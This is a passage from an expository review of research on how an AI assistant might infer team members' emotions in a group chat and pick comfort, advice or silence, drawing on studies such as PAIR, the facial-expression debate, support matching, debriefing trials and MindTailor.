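Dana's joke shows why the division matters. Suppose the refusal alone gives a 0.3 probability that she is untroubled. Suppose also that 80 percent of people who joke in a work chat are untroubled, compared with 70 percent of all people in work chats. The formula gives 0.3 × 0.8 / 0.7 = 0.34 for "untroubled" and 0.7 × 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.47 for "troubled". Rescaling these values to add up to 1 gives a 0.42 probability that Dana is untroubled. An assistant that skipped the division would get 0.63 and conclude that she was probably untroubled.

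Ong and colleagues found that this formula accurately predicted how observers thought a player felt when they saw the result of a gamble together with the player's face or words. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* (Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) tested the formula on a more varied set of 604 written scenarios, each paired with a photograph of a professional actor portraying it. Some participants rated the emotions in the scenario alone, others in the photograph alone and others in both together. Ratings of the scenario alone predicted ratings of the pair best (r = 0.865). The formula came close (0.840), and ratings of the face alone did much worse (0.660). Faces added information mainly for happiness and amusement. In a nationally representative sample, 77 percent of people relied mostly on the situation, 20 percent on the combination and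 4 percent on the face.

Faces mattered more in *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals* (Ortega, Murai and Whitney, 2025), which used videos. Across three studies, 944 people rated the valence and arousal of someone on screen, seeing only the person, only the surroundings, or both. The researchers compared a Bayesian model that gave more weight to the less ambiguous cue with a simple average of the two. For still frames, the average predicted the group's ratings slightly better (r = 0.895, against 0.872). For individual observers watching video, the Bayesian model predicted slightly better (0.596, against 0.589), and both models did better than either cue alone. Perhaps faces mattered more because the surroundings in a video only suggest what has happened, whereas a written scenario states it.

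The small gap between the two models suggests that, for a developer, using both sources matters more than weighting them exactly right. However, these experiments again tested agreement with other observers, not with the person being judged. If everyone assumes that Chidi wanted the grant, his expression may be the only evidence that he didn't.

### Two weeks of text and self-reports

An assistant in a group chat has to infer feelings mostly from words. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, tested how closely a system's inferences matched people's own ratings. Nineteen adults in the United States used PAIR, an emotional support companion built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for 14 days and completed 1,093 sessions. In each session, a participant typed or spoke about an event and rated their valence, arousal and dominance on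 nine-point scales. PAIR made its own estimates at the same time but hid them until the participant had submitted the ratings, to avoid influencing them. After a short guided conversation, both rated the participant's feelings again.

| | Valence | Dominance | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with self-report, before the conversation | 0.669 | 0.538 | 0.236 |
| Average size of error, in points | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.65 |
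| Correlation with self-report, after the conversation | 0.614 | 0.495 | 0.175 |
| Average estimate minus self-report, after the conversation | −0.13 | −0.39 | −1.10 |

Based on the squared correlations, PAIR's initial estimates accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in reported valence but only about 6 percent of the variation in reported arousal. So it could usually tell a good moment from a bad one, but was much worse at distinguishing an agitated person from a flat one.

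PAIR worked through the steps of an appraisal before giving an estimate. To measure how much these steps helped, Quan and colleagues ran the same language model without them. Its valence estimates correlated with self-report at 0.640, with an average error of 1.33 points. A word list, which scores a text by the emotional ratings of its words, had a correlation of 0.318 and an average error of 1.68 points. Most of the improvement over the word list therefore came from the language model itself, and the appraisal steps cut the model's error by about a tenth.

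In an earlier comparison on 30 real events, raters preferred a plain appraisal for single events with one clear cause. They preferred a more elaborate prompt, which also considered memory and bodily states, when several events interacted. The elaborate prompt produced unsupported links to the person's past when applied to simple events. An assistant would make this mistake if it explained Ben's mild reaction to the refusal by citing an old disappointment he had once mentioned.

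After the guided conversations, PAIR rated participants as calmer than they reported, with arousal estimates more than a point below their own. By participants' ratings, arousal fell slightly in sessions that began with anxiety, rose in sessions that began with dejection, and rose slightly overall. PAIR may have treated a soothing conversation as evidence that the person had calmed down. An AI system in the team's chat could make a similar mistake by posting something kind and concluding from Ana's "thanks" that she had calmed down.

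PAIR also overestimated how strongly people felt when they used strong language. Eight of the 19 participants described cases in which it identified the general direction of a feeling but misjudged its strength. One explained, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." Some participants changed how they wrote as a result. One softened her wording to stop PAIR from exaggerating, while another began naming her feelings outright because its first interpretations were too flat. These changes make later messages harder to interpret, because once someone has learned to soften her wording, a mild phrase no longer means what it did in the first week.

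The participants nevertheless felt understood. They gave PAIR an average of 5.45 out of 7 for understanding, and 96 percent of ratings were 5 or higher. These ratings barely correlated with the size of PAIR's errors (−0.014 for valence, 0.029 for arousal and 0.101 for dominance). Participants never saw PAIR's numerical estimates, and they said they valued that it asked about the situation and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. Since nearly all the ratings were high, the study had limited power to detect a relationship. Even so, a developer shouldn't take "it really gets me" as evidence that a system's estimates are accurate.

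Corrections from users should be the best evidence, and PAIR saved them each evening in a summary of the day of up to 150 words, along with past differences between its estimates and the person's ratings. Six participants said that it took their feedback into account. Nine said that their corrections didn't last, or that they eventually stopped correcting it. One reported that PAIR kept treating an event from three days earlier as current even after being told otherwise. Its error on valence did not decline by a statistically reliable amount over the two weeks. Forgetting a correction would be worse in a group, because Chidi would have to explain again, in front of everyone, that he isn't upset.

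The study was small, and its participants were 18 to 33 years old and mostly familiar with AI. Five of the original 24 withdrew. There was no control group, such as people writing a diary without PAIR, so the study can't establish that the conversations caused the changes in feeling that followed them. The conditions were also favorable, because participants were describing their feelings to a system that had asked about them, and they knew nobody else in their lives was reading. Colleagues in a shared chat say less and choose their words with one another in mind, so an assistant there would probably do worse.

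### The dispute over faces

On a video call, an assistant might also infer feelings from faces, where the law allows it. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, examined how reliably faces show anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for an observer to infer the emotion from the face.

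"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" (Barrett et al., 2019) identifies three weaknesses in the evidence that people's faces show what they feel. People often feel an emotion without making the expected face. They also make the same face for other reasons, such as scowling when they concentrate. Researchers haven't sufficiently documented the effects of context and culture, so a result from one setting may not hold in another.

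Reliability and specificity correspond to the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives the reliability of scowling as 30 percent for angry adults in urban cultures, though Barrett put it at about 25 percent in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019). Suppose the figure is 30 percent, and that people who aren't angry scowl 10 percent of the time. If the assistant thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Ana is angry, a scowl raises this to 43 percent, but it's still more likely that she isn't. The absence of a scowl is very weak evidence that she isn't angry, and lowers the probability only to 16 percent, because most angry people don't scowl.

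Researchers who defend a close link between emotions and expressions accept that the link is imperfect. In what Barrett and colleagues call the basic-emotion approach, each emotion has a typical facial configuration, and people depart from it for reasons separate from the emotion itself, such as suppressing what they feel. Barrett and colleagues contrast this with theories that treat the variation as part of the expression. In those theories, an angry person may scowl, smile or laugh, depending on which best helps them overcome an obstacle.

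*Mapping the Passions*, a reply in the same journal, objected that researchers had spent 50 years on six emotions and their prototypical faces, and proposed a much richer map of emotional experience and expression. Dacher Keltner, Jeffrey Brooks and Alan Cowen later described emotions as blends of 20 or more kinds without sharp boundaries, in an abstract that appears on the website of Hume AI, a company that sells models for analyzing audio. If they are right, the poor record of the six standard faces doesn't settle how much a face can reveal. But their view doesn't support a system that sorts faces into those six categories.

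Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, measured the link between emotions and facial expressions, but researchers disagreed about how to interpret the results. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average effect of 0.13 for emotions occurring together with their full predicted expressions, and 0.23 when they also counted partial expressions. The intensity of a reported emotion correlated at 0.30 with the intensity of the predicted expression. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted facial signals.

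Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same analyses. They pointed out that the association was up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. They argued that the association would have been larger if the primary analyses had included studies that compare the same person at different times and had counted amusement as happiness.

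Both sides can be right because they judge the same numbers by different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable evidence that emotions and expressions are connected. It also means that the intensity of one accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in the other, which is far too little for an assistant to decide how Ana feels from a single look at her face. Comparing people with themselves is more promising, since an assistant might learn how Ana's face changes from one occasion to the next.

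Actors don't consistently produce standard facial expressions either, although conveying emotion is their job. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analyzed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity.

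Faces may reveal appraisals more directly than they reveal emotions. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes theories in which a particular appraisal produces a particular facial movement, and observers infer the appraisals before they name an emotion. If so, the assistant would not need to decide whether Chidi looked "sad". It could look for signs of whether he had taken the refusal as a setback, which is the point it is most likely to have wrong.

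### Tone of voice

Tone of voice may carry the information about arousal that words leave out. Participants in the PAIR study spoke in 221 of the 1,093 sessions, but the system converted speech to text before estimating anything and kept no record of how they sounded. One participant said that without meeting face to face it was harder to judge "how upset you are". Quan and colleagues suggest adding features of speech such as rhythm and pitch, but their study can't show how much these would help.

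A system that listened to Ana would face the same two questions as one that watched her. How often does she raise her voice when she is upset, and how often when she isn't? If she is loud on every call because her microphone is bad, her volume is no evidence that she is upset. Combining a voice model with a face model doesn't remove the problem, because a person who is hiding a feeling usually tries to control both voice and face.

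### Display rules, jokes and masks

People often hide or exaggerate feelings because others expect them to. Psychologists call such expectations display rules. In *The Information in Emotion Communication*, Kerr and Scharp (2020) treat emotional expression as a message sent through a channel that introduces errors. They note that social norms about when, where and how much to show an emotion can depend on class, race, nationality and gender, among other things.

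The formula for combining cues assumes, as Goel and colleagues point out, that a situation affects someone's expression only through their emotion. Display rules violate this assumption. After the refusal, the team expects disappointment, and this can affect what Chidi writes regardless of what he feels. The assistant would do better to estimate how likely a message is given both the feeling and the audience, or P(x | e, audience).

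Suppose Chidi finally writes "gutted". If he would write this with probability 0.4 when distressed and 0.3 when relieved but keeping up appearances, the likelihood ratio is only 1.3 in favor of distress. Now suppose he writes "honestly, a bit relieved". The probability that he would say this in front of Ana is perhaps 0.05 if he is relieved and 0.001 if he is distressed, which gives a ratio of 50 in favor of relief. A message that goes against what the group expects is therefore much stronger evidence than one that conforms to it. Private messages can also be more informative, because Chidi has fewer people to keep up appearances for.

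Dana's joke is also ambiguous. The earlier calculation used a figure for everyone who jokes in work chats, but Dana is new and may joke to get on with her colleagues whether or not the news worries her. If she is equally likely to joke either way, the joke is no evidence about her feelings, and the assistant should go back to 0.3. The joke may still be evidence of what she wants from the group, since she may hope somebody will laugh.

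The assistant's errors are likely to be larger if it learned what expressions mean from people unlike the group's members. Ong and colleagues cite research showing that people from different cultures read emotions from faces in systematically different ways. For example, East Asian participants tend to look longer at the eyes than Western participants do. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal emotion perception from two studies with a semi-nomadic people in northern Tanzania. If observers from one culture label the training data, the system learns to read everyone's face as those observers would.

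Similar errors can affect autistic people, whose tone, face or wording may not match the patterns a system has learned. Suppose Ben is autistic and writes short, flat messages whatever his mood, while people in general write such a message with probability 0.6 when they are upset and 0.2 when they aren't. An assistant that starts with a 30 percent chance that Ben is upset would raise it to 56 percent after reading one. But Ben is equally likely to write this way whether or not he is upset, so the estimate should stay at 30 percent. The assistant would overestimate the chance that he is upset nearly every time he wrote.

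Barrett and colleagues note that treatment plans for autistic people often include learning to match standard facial configurations with emotion labels, and that this training doesn't carry over well to real life. The assistant needs a record of how Ben writes on good days and bad ones, and of what he has said about those days. A separate set of rules for autistic people wouldn't help, because they differ from one another as much as anyone else does.

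Such a record can go out of date. One participant in the PAIR study complained that the system relied too heavily on what he had said when he signed up and treated occasional activities as habits. If the assistant decides in March that flat messages are normal for Ben, it may not notice when they later get even shorter because he is worried about his salary.

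## Predicting what kind of response a person wants

Suppose the assistant has judged everyone's feelings correctly, and that Ben had hoped for more than he admitted, so he and Ana are equally disappointed. Ana wants somebody to go to lunch with her and talk about anything except the reviewers, while Ben wants a list of other funders with deadlines before the summer. Even if their valence, arousal and dominance were identical, a message that pleased one would irritate the other.

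The assistant now needs to estimate P(w | e, o, s), the probability that a person wants response w, given their emotion e, the event o and their situation s. The situation includes what they can still do about the event, who has already comforted them and what work they have due soon. Without this information, the assistant has little basis for choosing between comfort and advice, because comfort was only slightly more popular than advice in the survey by Tran and colleagues.

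### Matching the support to the event

In 1990 the psychologists Carolyn Cutrona and Daniel Russell proposed optimal matching theory. They argued that support helps most when it fits the demands of the event, and that these depend largely on whether the person can control what happens. Advice or practical help will be useful to Ben if he can still do something about next year's salary, but comfort fits better if his father has died, because he can't change that.

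*An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* (Batenburg and Das, 2014) summarizes the fuller version of the theory. This version adds esteem support, such as telling someone they are good at their job, and network support, which gives a sense of belonging to a group, to emotional, informational and practical support. Besides controllability, it covers how undesirable the event is, how long its consequences last and which area of life it affects. For example, someone who has lost money may need money, and someone who has failed at something may need esteem support.

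The theory is harder to apply to the refused bid than to a bereavement. The funder's decision is final unless an appeal succeeds, but the next application is largely up to the team. Control also varies between members, since Ana can appeal as the lead applicant and Dana can't. Batenburg and Das point out that most studies let the researcher classify the event, although people have their own views of how controllable it is. An assistant would therefore need to estimate how much control Ana thinks she has.

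The evidence for matching is mixed. Batenburg and Das cite several studies that found the predicted effects and several that didn't. Other researchers have tried matching support to the way a person asks for it, and *When support is needed* (Liu, Kornfield and colleagues, 2017) describes two examples. In an experiment by Cutrona and colleagues, people who had told their spouse about their emotions were more satisfied when the spouse replied with emotional support. In an online breast cancer group, women who asked questions were more satisfied with information than with emotional support, but women who disclosed emotions were equally satisfied with either.

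Liu and colleagues ran their own test in an online forum for people recovering from alcohol use disorder. Over a year, 130 people posted 778 messages that sought support, either by asking for it or by disclosing something personal, and received 1,340 supportive replies. The researchers recorded whether each person thanked the people who replied. The odds of thanks were 1.87 times as high after emotional support, while information and offers of company had no reliable effect. Matching the kind of reply to the way a person sought support made no detectable difference. People who had asked directly for help were not especially likely to give thanks for information, nor were people who had disclosed emotions especially likely to give thanks for comfort.

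However, a thank-you is a limited measure, because people tend to give thanks for a kind word right away, while advice may not prove useful until a week later, when nobody returns to the thread. Only 119 of the messages asked for help directly, so the study could also have missed a modest matching effect.

The forum's members often comforted people who seemed to need it least. When a message expressed only positive emotions, 86.6 percent of the replies included emotional support. When it expressed only negative ones, 66.1 percent included emotional support and 78.0 percent included information or advice. A model trained on such replies would learn to answer distress with suggestions, even though the people in distress were more likely to thank others for comfort.

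### Comfort or a new view of the event

The psychologist Bernard Rimé has proposed that people who share an emotional experience have different needs at different times. During the emotional episode, they have socio-affective needs, such as comfort and understanding. They also have cognitive needs, and to stop going over the event afterwards, they need to find a new meaning in it or change their goals. Rimé adds a need for action, in the form of new experiences. Ana might want sympathy on the afternoon of the refusal and, a few days later, help seeing it as one decision by one panel.

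Batenburg and Das tested whether support works better when it matches how a person is dealing with the experience. They had 115 people, mostly students, write for 15 minutes about a very stressful event. Half wrote about their deepest emotions. The other half practiced cognitive reappraisal by writing about the event's consequences, its opportunities and how they had coped. Each participant then received a comforting message, a reappraisal message or no message. The researchers had written the messages in advance but presented them as coming from another participant.

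The comforting message said the experience must have been intense and that the sender had been through something similar. The reappraisal message expressed admiration for how the writer had dealt with the situation and said that learning from such experiences would help in the future. Batenburg and Das expected comfort to work best for people who had written about their emotions. The table shows how those people felt afterwards, on scales where 5 is worst.

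| Message received | Negative emotion | Physical and other symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Reappraisal | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Comfort | 2.35 | 1.86 |
| None | 2.19 | 1.69 |

Comforting messages did no better than no message. Reappraisal messages did better than both, although their advantage over no message was only marginally significant for symptoms. Among people who had already reappraised the event in writing, the messages made no reliable difference.

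Participants couldn't tell which message was more effective. They rated the two almost equally for appropriateness, pleasantness and supportiveness (3.21 out of 5 for comfort and 3.17 for reappraisal), and these ratings barely correlated with how they felt (r = 0.09). So a developer training an assistant on these ratings couldn't have used them to find out which message relieved distress.

This study is too limited to show that an assistant should always offer a new perspective. Each group that wrote about emotions had only about 18 people, and the study used only one message for each type of support. The reappraisal message also contained praise, which may explain part of its effect. When the researchers controlled for how serious the event was, the interaction between writing and message became only marginally significant (p = 0.059). They measured feelings immediately afterwards, so the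 effect may not have lasted.

Timing also matters. Nearly half of the participants wrote about events that had happened about two or more years earlier, and all of them had just spent 15 minutes writing about the experience. Ana heard about the refusal an hour ago and has typed one line, so telling her now that she will learn from it could easily sound dismissive. An assistant also couldn't honestly send the comforting message from the experiment, because it has never been through something similar.

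### Wanting to be heard and wanting to help

People may want a different kind of support from the kind they like to give. Bernecker, Banschback and colleagues (2017), in *A Web-Disseminated Self-Help and Peer Support Program Could Fill Gaps*, surveyed 592 American adults about a proposed program in which two people who know each other take turns talking about their problems and listening. For each of several skills, respondents rated how important it was to learn it themselves and how important it was for their partner to learn it.

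| Skill | Very or extremely important for partner | Very or extremely important for self |
|---|---|---|
| Genuinely listening | 80.6% | 61.9% |
| Paying attention | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Helping to think through decisions | 59.1% | 62.6% |
| Giving advice | 52.4% | 58.3% |

Respondents wanted their partners to become better listeners far more than they wanted to improve their own listening. They wanted to get better at giving advice more than they wanted their partners to, but the average difference was only 0.11 on a seven-point scale. Slightly more of them valued learning to listen than learning to give advice, so they weren't simply keen to fix other people's problems. Over half also wanted a partner who could advise them. The survey asked about skills in general, before any particular event, so it supports listening as a starting point but doesn't show which people want a plan.

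Understanding someone well doesn't necessarily make a helper listen more. In *The Role of Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Spouses' Support Interactions*, Verhofstadt, Devoldre and colleagues (2016) studied 45 couples. Each partner had up to ten minutes to talk about a personal problem that the relationship hadn't caused, such as stress at work. Both partners then watched a recording that paused every minute so they could write down what they had been thinking and feeling and guess the other's thoughts and feelings.

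Partners who guessed more accurately gave more advice and practical help. They may have had more to suggest because they understood the problem, or they may have correctly seen that the other person wanted suggestions. The association fits both explanations. An assistant with better information about Ana's problem might likewise offer more solutions, whether or not she wanted them.

According to Verhofstadt and colleagues, helpers find it hard to know what someone wants because people in distress often hint, complain or sigh, and assume that their partner will understand. If Ana writes "well, that's two years gone", she may want sympathy, help saving the work, or nothing in particular.

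### Support that goes unnoticed or unrequested

Even support that a person wants can remind them that they have a problem, or suggest that others think they can't cope. In *Invisible Support and Adjustment to Stress* (2000), Niall Bolger, Adam Zuckerman and Ronald Kessler studied couples in which one partner was preparing for the New York bar examination. Both partners kept daily diaries, so the researchers could compare the support one partner reported giving with the support the other reported receiving. Support helped the examinee's mood most when the partner reported giving it but the examinee didn't report receiving it. When examinees did report receiving support, their mood tended to be worse.

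A partner may give more obvious support on days when the examinee is already struggling, which could explain part of this pattern. But Bolger and David Amarel later found a similar advantage for unnoticed support in experiments where they controlled what kind of help people received before a stressful task.

Support from an assistant is very noticeable in a group chat, particularly if the message begins with Ben's name. The assistant could instead post the funding deadlines as an ordinary planning item for the whole team. Ben would get his list without the assistant telling his colleagues that he was worried about money.

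People from different cultures may also differ in whether they want to ask for support. *Did you really need to ask?* (Lawley, Willett et al., 2019) reviews research comparing independent cultures, where people tend to see themselves as autonomous, with interdependent cultures, where people define themselves more by their relationships and groups. In one study, Asians and Asian Americans asked for less support, especially emotional support, than European Americans did. The researchers suggested that the Asian and Asian American participants may have worried about burdening others, losing dignity or disturbing the group's harmony.

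Asking for support may also change how people feel when they receive it. Another study in the review found that Asian Americans had higher self-esteem and less stress after receiving support they hadn't asked for than after receiving support they had asked for. For European Americans, whether they had asked made no difference. So a rule that an assistant should comfort only people who ask for comfort would suit some members of a group better than others.

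For their own study of people who gave support, Lawley and colleagues asked 79 students in Singapore and 88 in the United States to reconstruct two of their days, episode by episode. The recipient had asked for help in only 27 percent of the episodes in which students gave support. American students reported more negative emotion when they gave more of the support that others had requested. Students in Singapore reported the most negative emotion when they didn't meet a request. Since giving and receiving followed different patterns, an assistant can't learn what recipients want just by observing what makes helpers feel good.

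These are average differences, measured mostly among students, and they are weak evidence about any one person. An assistant that guessed a member's culture from a surname, then used that guess to predict what the member wants, would be making two uncertain inferences. If Chidi has never asked the team for comfort, that is better evidence of what he wants than his name is, but it doesn't show whether he would welcome comfort he hadn't asked for.

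### People who would rather not talk

Helpers often assume that people need to talk after a shocking event, and that those who don't talk will have problems later. Seery, Silver and colleagues (2008) could test this in *Expressing Thoughts and Feelings Following a Collective Trauma* because an American survey company had invited its panel on September 11, 2001, to share their thoughts on the day's events if they wished. The company had recruited the panel through random telephone dialing and already had information about members' health before the attacks.

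Of 2,138 people who saw the question and later took part in the study, 1,559 wrote something and 579 (27 percent) chose not to. The researchers surveyed them at about 2, 6, 12, 18 and 24 months, measuring general distress, symptoms of post-traumatic stress and physical health. The people who chose not to write did better than those who wrote something, which suggests that their silence was not a sign of trouble. Among people who answered, longer responses predicted worse outcomes.

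Seery said in University at Buffalo's *It's Okay to Keep Those Feelings Inside, New Study Suggests* (2008) that the team had tested various alternative explanations and that "nothing else accounts for this effect". But the study can't establish that writing harmed anyone, because people chose whether to write. Those who felt worse may have had more to say. Some of the 579 who didn't write may also have talked for hours with their families and not wanted to repeat it to a survey company. The finding is most useful as a prediction, since it means that declining an invitation to talk isn't in itself a reason for alarm.

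Chidi's silence is a little different because nobody has invited him to talk. But if a colleague asks how he is and he changes the subject, the assistant shouldn't take that as a sign that he needs more encouragement.

Psychological debriefing provides a stronger test, because researchers have randomly assigned people to receive it. According to the Society of Clinical Psychology's *Psychological Debriefing for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, it is usually a single one-to-three-hour session in the days after a traumatic event, often in a group. An essential aim is for people to express their thoughts and feelings early, in the hope of preventing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

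*Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) reviewed trials of single debriefing sessions with individuals for Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews of health research. The review reported standardized mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of the scores. Positive values here mean that people who received debriefing had more severe PTSD symptoms.

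| Time after debriefing | Standardized difference in PTSD severity |
|---|---|
| 1–4 months | 0.11 |
| 6–13 months | 0.26 |
| 3 years | 0.17 |

None of these figures shows a benefit from debriefing. The 95 percent confidence interval for the second runs from 0.01 to 0.50, which suggests slight harm, while the interval at three years (−0.34 to 0.67) is too wide to show whether debriefing helped or harmed. Rose and colleagues also found no evidence that debriefing reduced depression or anxiety, and concluded that compulsory debriefing of trauma victims should stop. *Single session debriefing after psychological trauma* (2002), a meta-analysis by Van Emmerik, Kamphuis and colleagues of sessions within a month of the event, similarly found that the most widely used form of debriefing did no better than no intervention.

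Some evidence favors early intervention. The Effective Health Care Alliance Programme's *Does brief psychological debriefing help manage psychological distress after trauma* (2006) mentions a trial of 77 people in which counseling within ten hours led to better outcomes than counseling after more than 48 hours. That trial compared early sessions with late ones, so it doesn't show that either was better than no counseling. Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder*, found some benefits from longer programs, but the evidence was low-certainty and they didn't recommend offering them to everyone exposed to a trauma.

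Expressing feelings can help some people. Seery and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 146 randomized studies, in which people who wrote or talked about a personal experience had better psychological and physical health on average. The meta-analysis found no significant effect on post-traumatic stress, and participants were describing events from 15 months earlier, on average. *The Event-Specific Benefits of Writing About a Difficult Life Experience* describes a study in which people wrote about the September 11 attacks within two months, and those who used more emotional and reflective words reported coping better.

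Talking may also benefit a group in ways that symptom scores don't measure. *Collective Emotions and Social Resilience in the Digital Traces* (Garcia and Rimé, 2019) analyzed posts by 62,114 Twitter users around the Paris attacks of November 2015. Users who took part more in the shared emotional response later used more words to do with helping others, social life and positive feelings. The study didn't measure mental health, and people who were already sociable may have been more likely to join in. Still, Ana, Ben and Dana may feel closer after half an hour of complaining about the funder, even if none of them recovers any faster.

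A refused grant is far less serious than a terrorist attack, so the numbers don't apply to it directly. But the evidence goes against the belief that everyone must talk, even after the kind of event where people hold that belief most strongly. An assistant can let Ana talk at length without asking Chidi to join in. Stephen Joseph, a psychologist who specializes in trauma after disasters, similarly cautioned in BBC News' *Bottling it up 'can ease trauma'* (2008) against generalizing about the right approach for all patients.

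### How language models choose a response

Researchers have often treated choosing a kind of support as a labeling problem. ESConv, a dataset that Siyang Liu and colleagues published in 2021, contains about a thousand conversations between people seeking support and people trained to give it. Each of the supporter's turns has a strategy label, such as asking a question, reflecting the person's feelings, reassuring them, giving information or making a suggestion. A system trained on these conversations can first predict a label and then write a reply to fit it. The predicted label lets a developer see, for example, that the system chose to reassure someone who wanted suggestions.

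Some labels, such as self-disclosure (describing a similar experience of one's own), don't suit an AI system. The labels also don't specify a response's content, since "suggestion" covers both a list of funders for Ben and a breathing exercise he would hate.

Language models can also overuse a few strategies. Kang, Kim and colleagues reported in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?* (2024) that models strongly preferred some ESConv strategies over others, and that these preferences made their support less effective. Those models are now old, and newer ones may choose better.

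An assistant can be right to use one strategy often, because some wrong guesses do more harm than others. In the invented example below, the assistant thinks Ana most likely wants advice. The number in each cell is how good or bad that message would be for her.

| Message | Wants comfort (0.40) | Wants advice (0.45) | Wants to be left alone (0.15) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | +3 | +1 | −1 | 1.50 |
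| Advice | −2 | +4 | −3 | 0.55 |

Comfort is the better choice here, even though Ana is more likely to want advice, because unwanted advice does more damage than unwanted comfort. If the probability that she wants to be left alone stays at 0.15, advice becomes the better choice only when the probability that she wants it rises above about 0.57. A model that always chooses comfort would give the same reply in this case, but it would keep comforting Ana even after she asked which budget line the reviewers disliked. Developers can test for this fixed preference by changing what a person says they want and checking whether the model's strategy changes.

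### Using what a person has said before

More recent systems use a person's history to try to infer what kind of response they want. *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) describes a system that answers Reddit posts about emotional problems. It first finds the person's most relevant posts from the preceding year and uses them to write a case formulation, a structured summary of the kind therapists use. The formulation covers the person's character, the concern underlying the post, its history and the sort of reply that might suit them. The system then drafts a reply.

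Three copies of a language model criticize the draft reply. One looks for ways to reframe the problem, another checks that the reply accepts and validates the person, and the third looks for practical steps. These roles roughly correspond to offering a new view of the event, comfort and advice. In each round, the system revises the draft using at most two of their criticisms. When this version was compared with one that applied every criticism, a language model acting as judge preferred the limited version 62.5 percent of the time.

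Han and colleagues also asked 50 people to rate replies to their own posts. These ratings are better evidence of what the posters wanted than an outsider's opinion. All the replies came from the same fairly small language model, used in four ways.

| System | Empathy (out of 5) | Helpfulness (out of 5) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindTailor | 3.98 | 3.56 | 2.04 |
| ES-VR, which reinforces a person's positive values | 3.80 | 3.30 | 2.42 |
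| MentalAgora, in which counselor agents debate strategies | 3.24 | 3.56 | 2.58 |
| Plain instructions with the post history | 3.76 | 2.82 | 2.96 |

MentalAgora tied for most helpful but scored lowest on empathy, so people could find a reply useful without feeling understood. The plain system came last overall, even though it had the person's history and ES-VR and MentalAgora did not. Giving a model more information about Ana may therefore help little unless the model also works out how that information should affect the reply. With 50 raters, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

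One of Han and colleagues' examples shows how a personalized reply can go wrong. A person with a physically demanding job asked why they crashed so hard after work. They were skipping lunch because their medication suppressed hunger, and they were taking less of it than prescribed. Their earlier posts showed that they feared medication. MindTailor praised their cautious approach to the medication and suggested snacks, cooling breaks and contact with people in the same position. The printed replies from MentalAgora and ES-VR were more generic but, unlike MindTailor's, both mentioned talking to a doctor. Han and colleagues present MindTailor's reply as a success because it fits the person's preferences. The reply may well have been what the person wanted to hear, but someone who is changing a prescribed dose and feels exhausted probably needs to talk to a doctor.

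The system sometimes made more obvious errors, too. It merged separate statements into quotations the person had never written, moved dates by a year, or rated posts containing explicit language about a crisis as low-risk. If it invented a quotation from Ben in a team chat, colleagues who knew he hadn't said it would see the error.

### Types of user

A developer with no history for a new user might start from what similar users want. *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,090 people in China about the support they got from conversational AI and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into five groups. The largest group, with 378 people, scored highest on emotional support and companionship, but was also above average on information and practical help. A group of 174 scored highest on information and practical help and well below average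 on emotional support. Another group, of 154 people, got little support of any kind from AI.

So a system that classed each user as "emotional" or "practical" would misdescribe the largest group. That group also reported the lowest well-being, averaging 1.73 against 3.60 among people who got little support from AI. They may have turned to AI because they lacked support elsewhere, and they reported receiving the least support from other people. But they also reported the least need for it, which fits that explanation less well. The study was exploratory, and its design can't show whether using AI affected anyone's well-being. The researchers also chose the number of groups partly by judgment, so another team might have chosen four or six.

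These groups describe how people use AI in general, but Kalokerinos and colleagues found that motives shift from one event to the next, so Ben's usual pattern is only a starting point. If he has mostly used the assistant for spreadsheets, it could tentatively expect him to want something practical. If he then writes that he can't face looking at another application form today, it can leave the list of funders for later.

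## Handling several people and the relations between them

If the assistant posts the list of funders for Ben, Ana and Chidi will read it too. Ana may conclude that everyone has already moved on from her bid, and Chidi may see another year of applications he had hoped to avoid. A reply meant for one member therefore has to account for the others, including how they feel about that member.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *RESCUE-BENCH* that applying the methods for one person to each of the four members separately leaves out how the members relate to one another. They describe those relations formally and provide a test of how well language models can infer them.

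### States, attitudes and patterns

Hu and colleagues divide a conversation into short segments and describe the group in each segment at three levels. Each person i has a state, sᵢ, made up of an emotion and its intensity. Person i also has an attitude, gᵢⱼ, toward every other person j. The group as a whole has a relation pattern, ρ, such as escalation, withdrawal or repair.

Two people's attitudes toward each other can differ. Ana may see Chidi as a loyal colleague who shares her loss, while Chidi feels guilty toward Ana because he is relieved about something that has ruined her week. A single score for "the relationship between Ana and Chidi" couldn't represent this difference.

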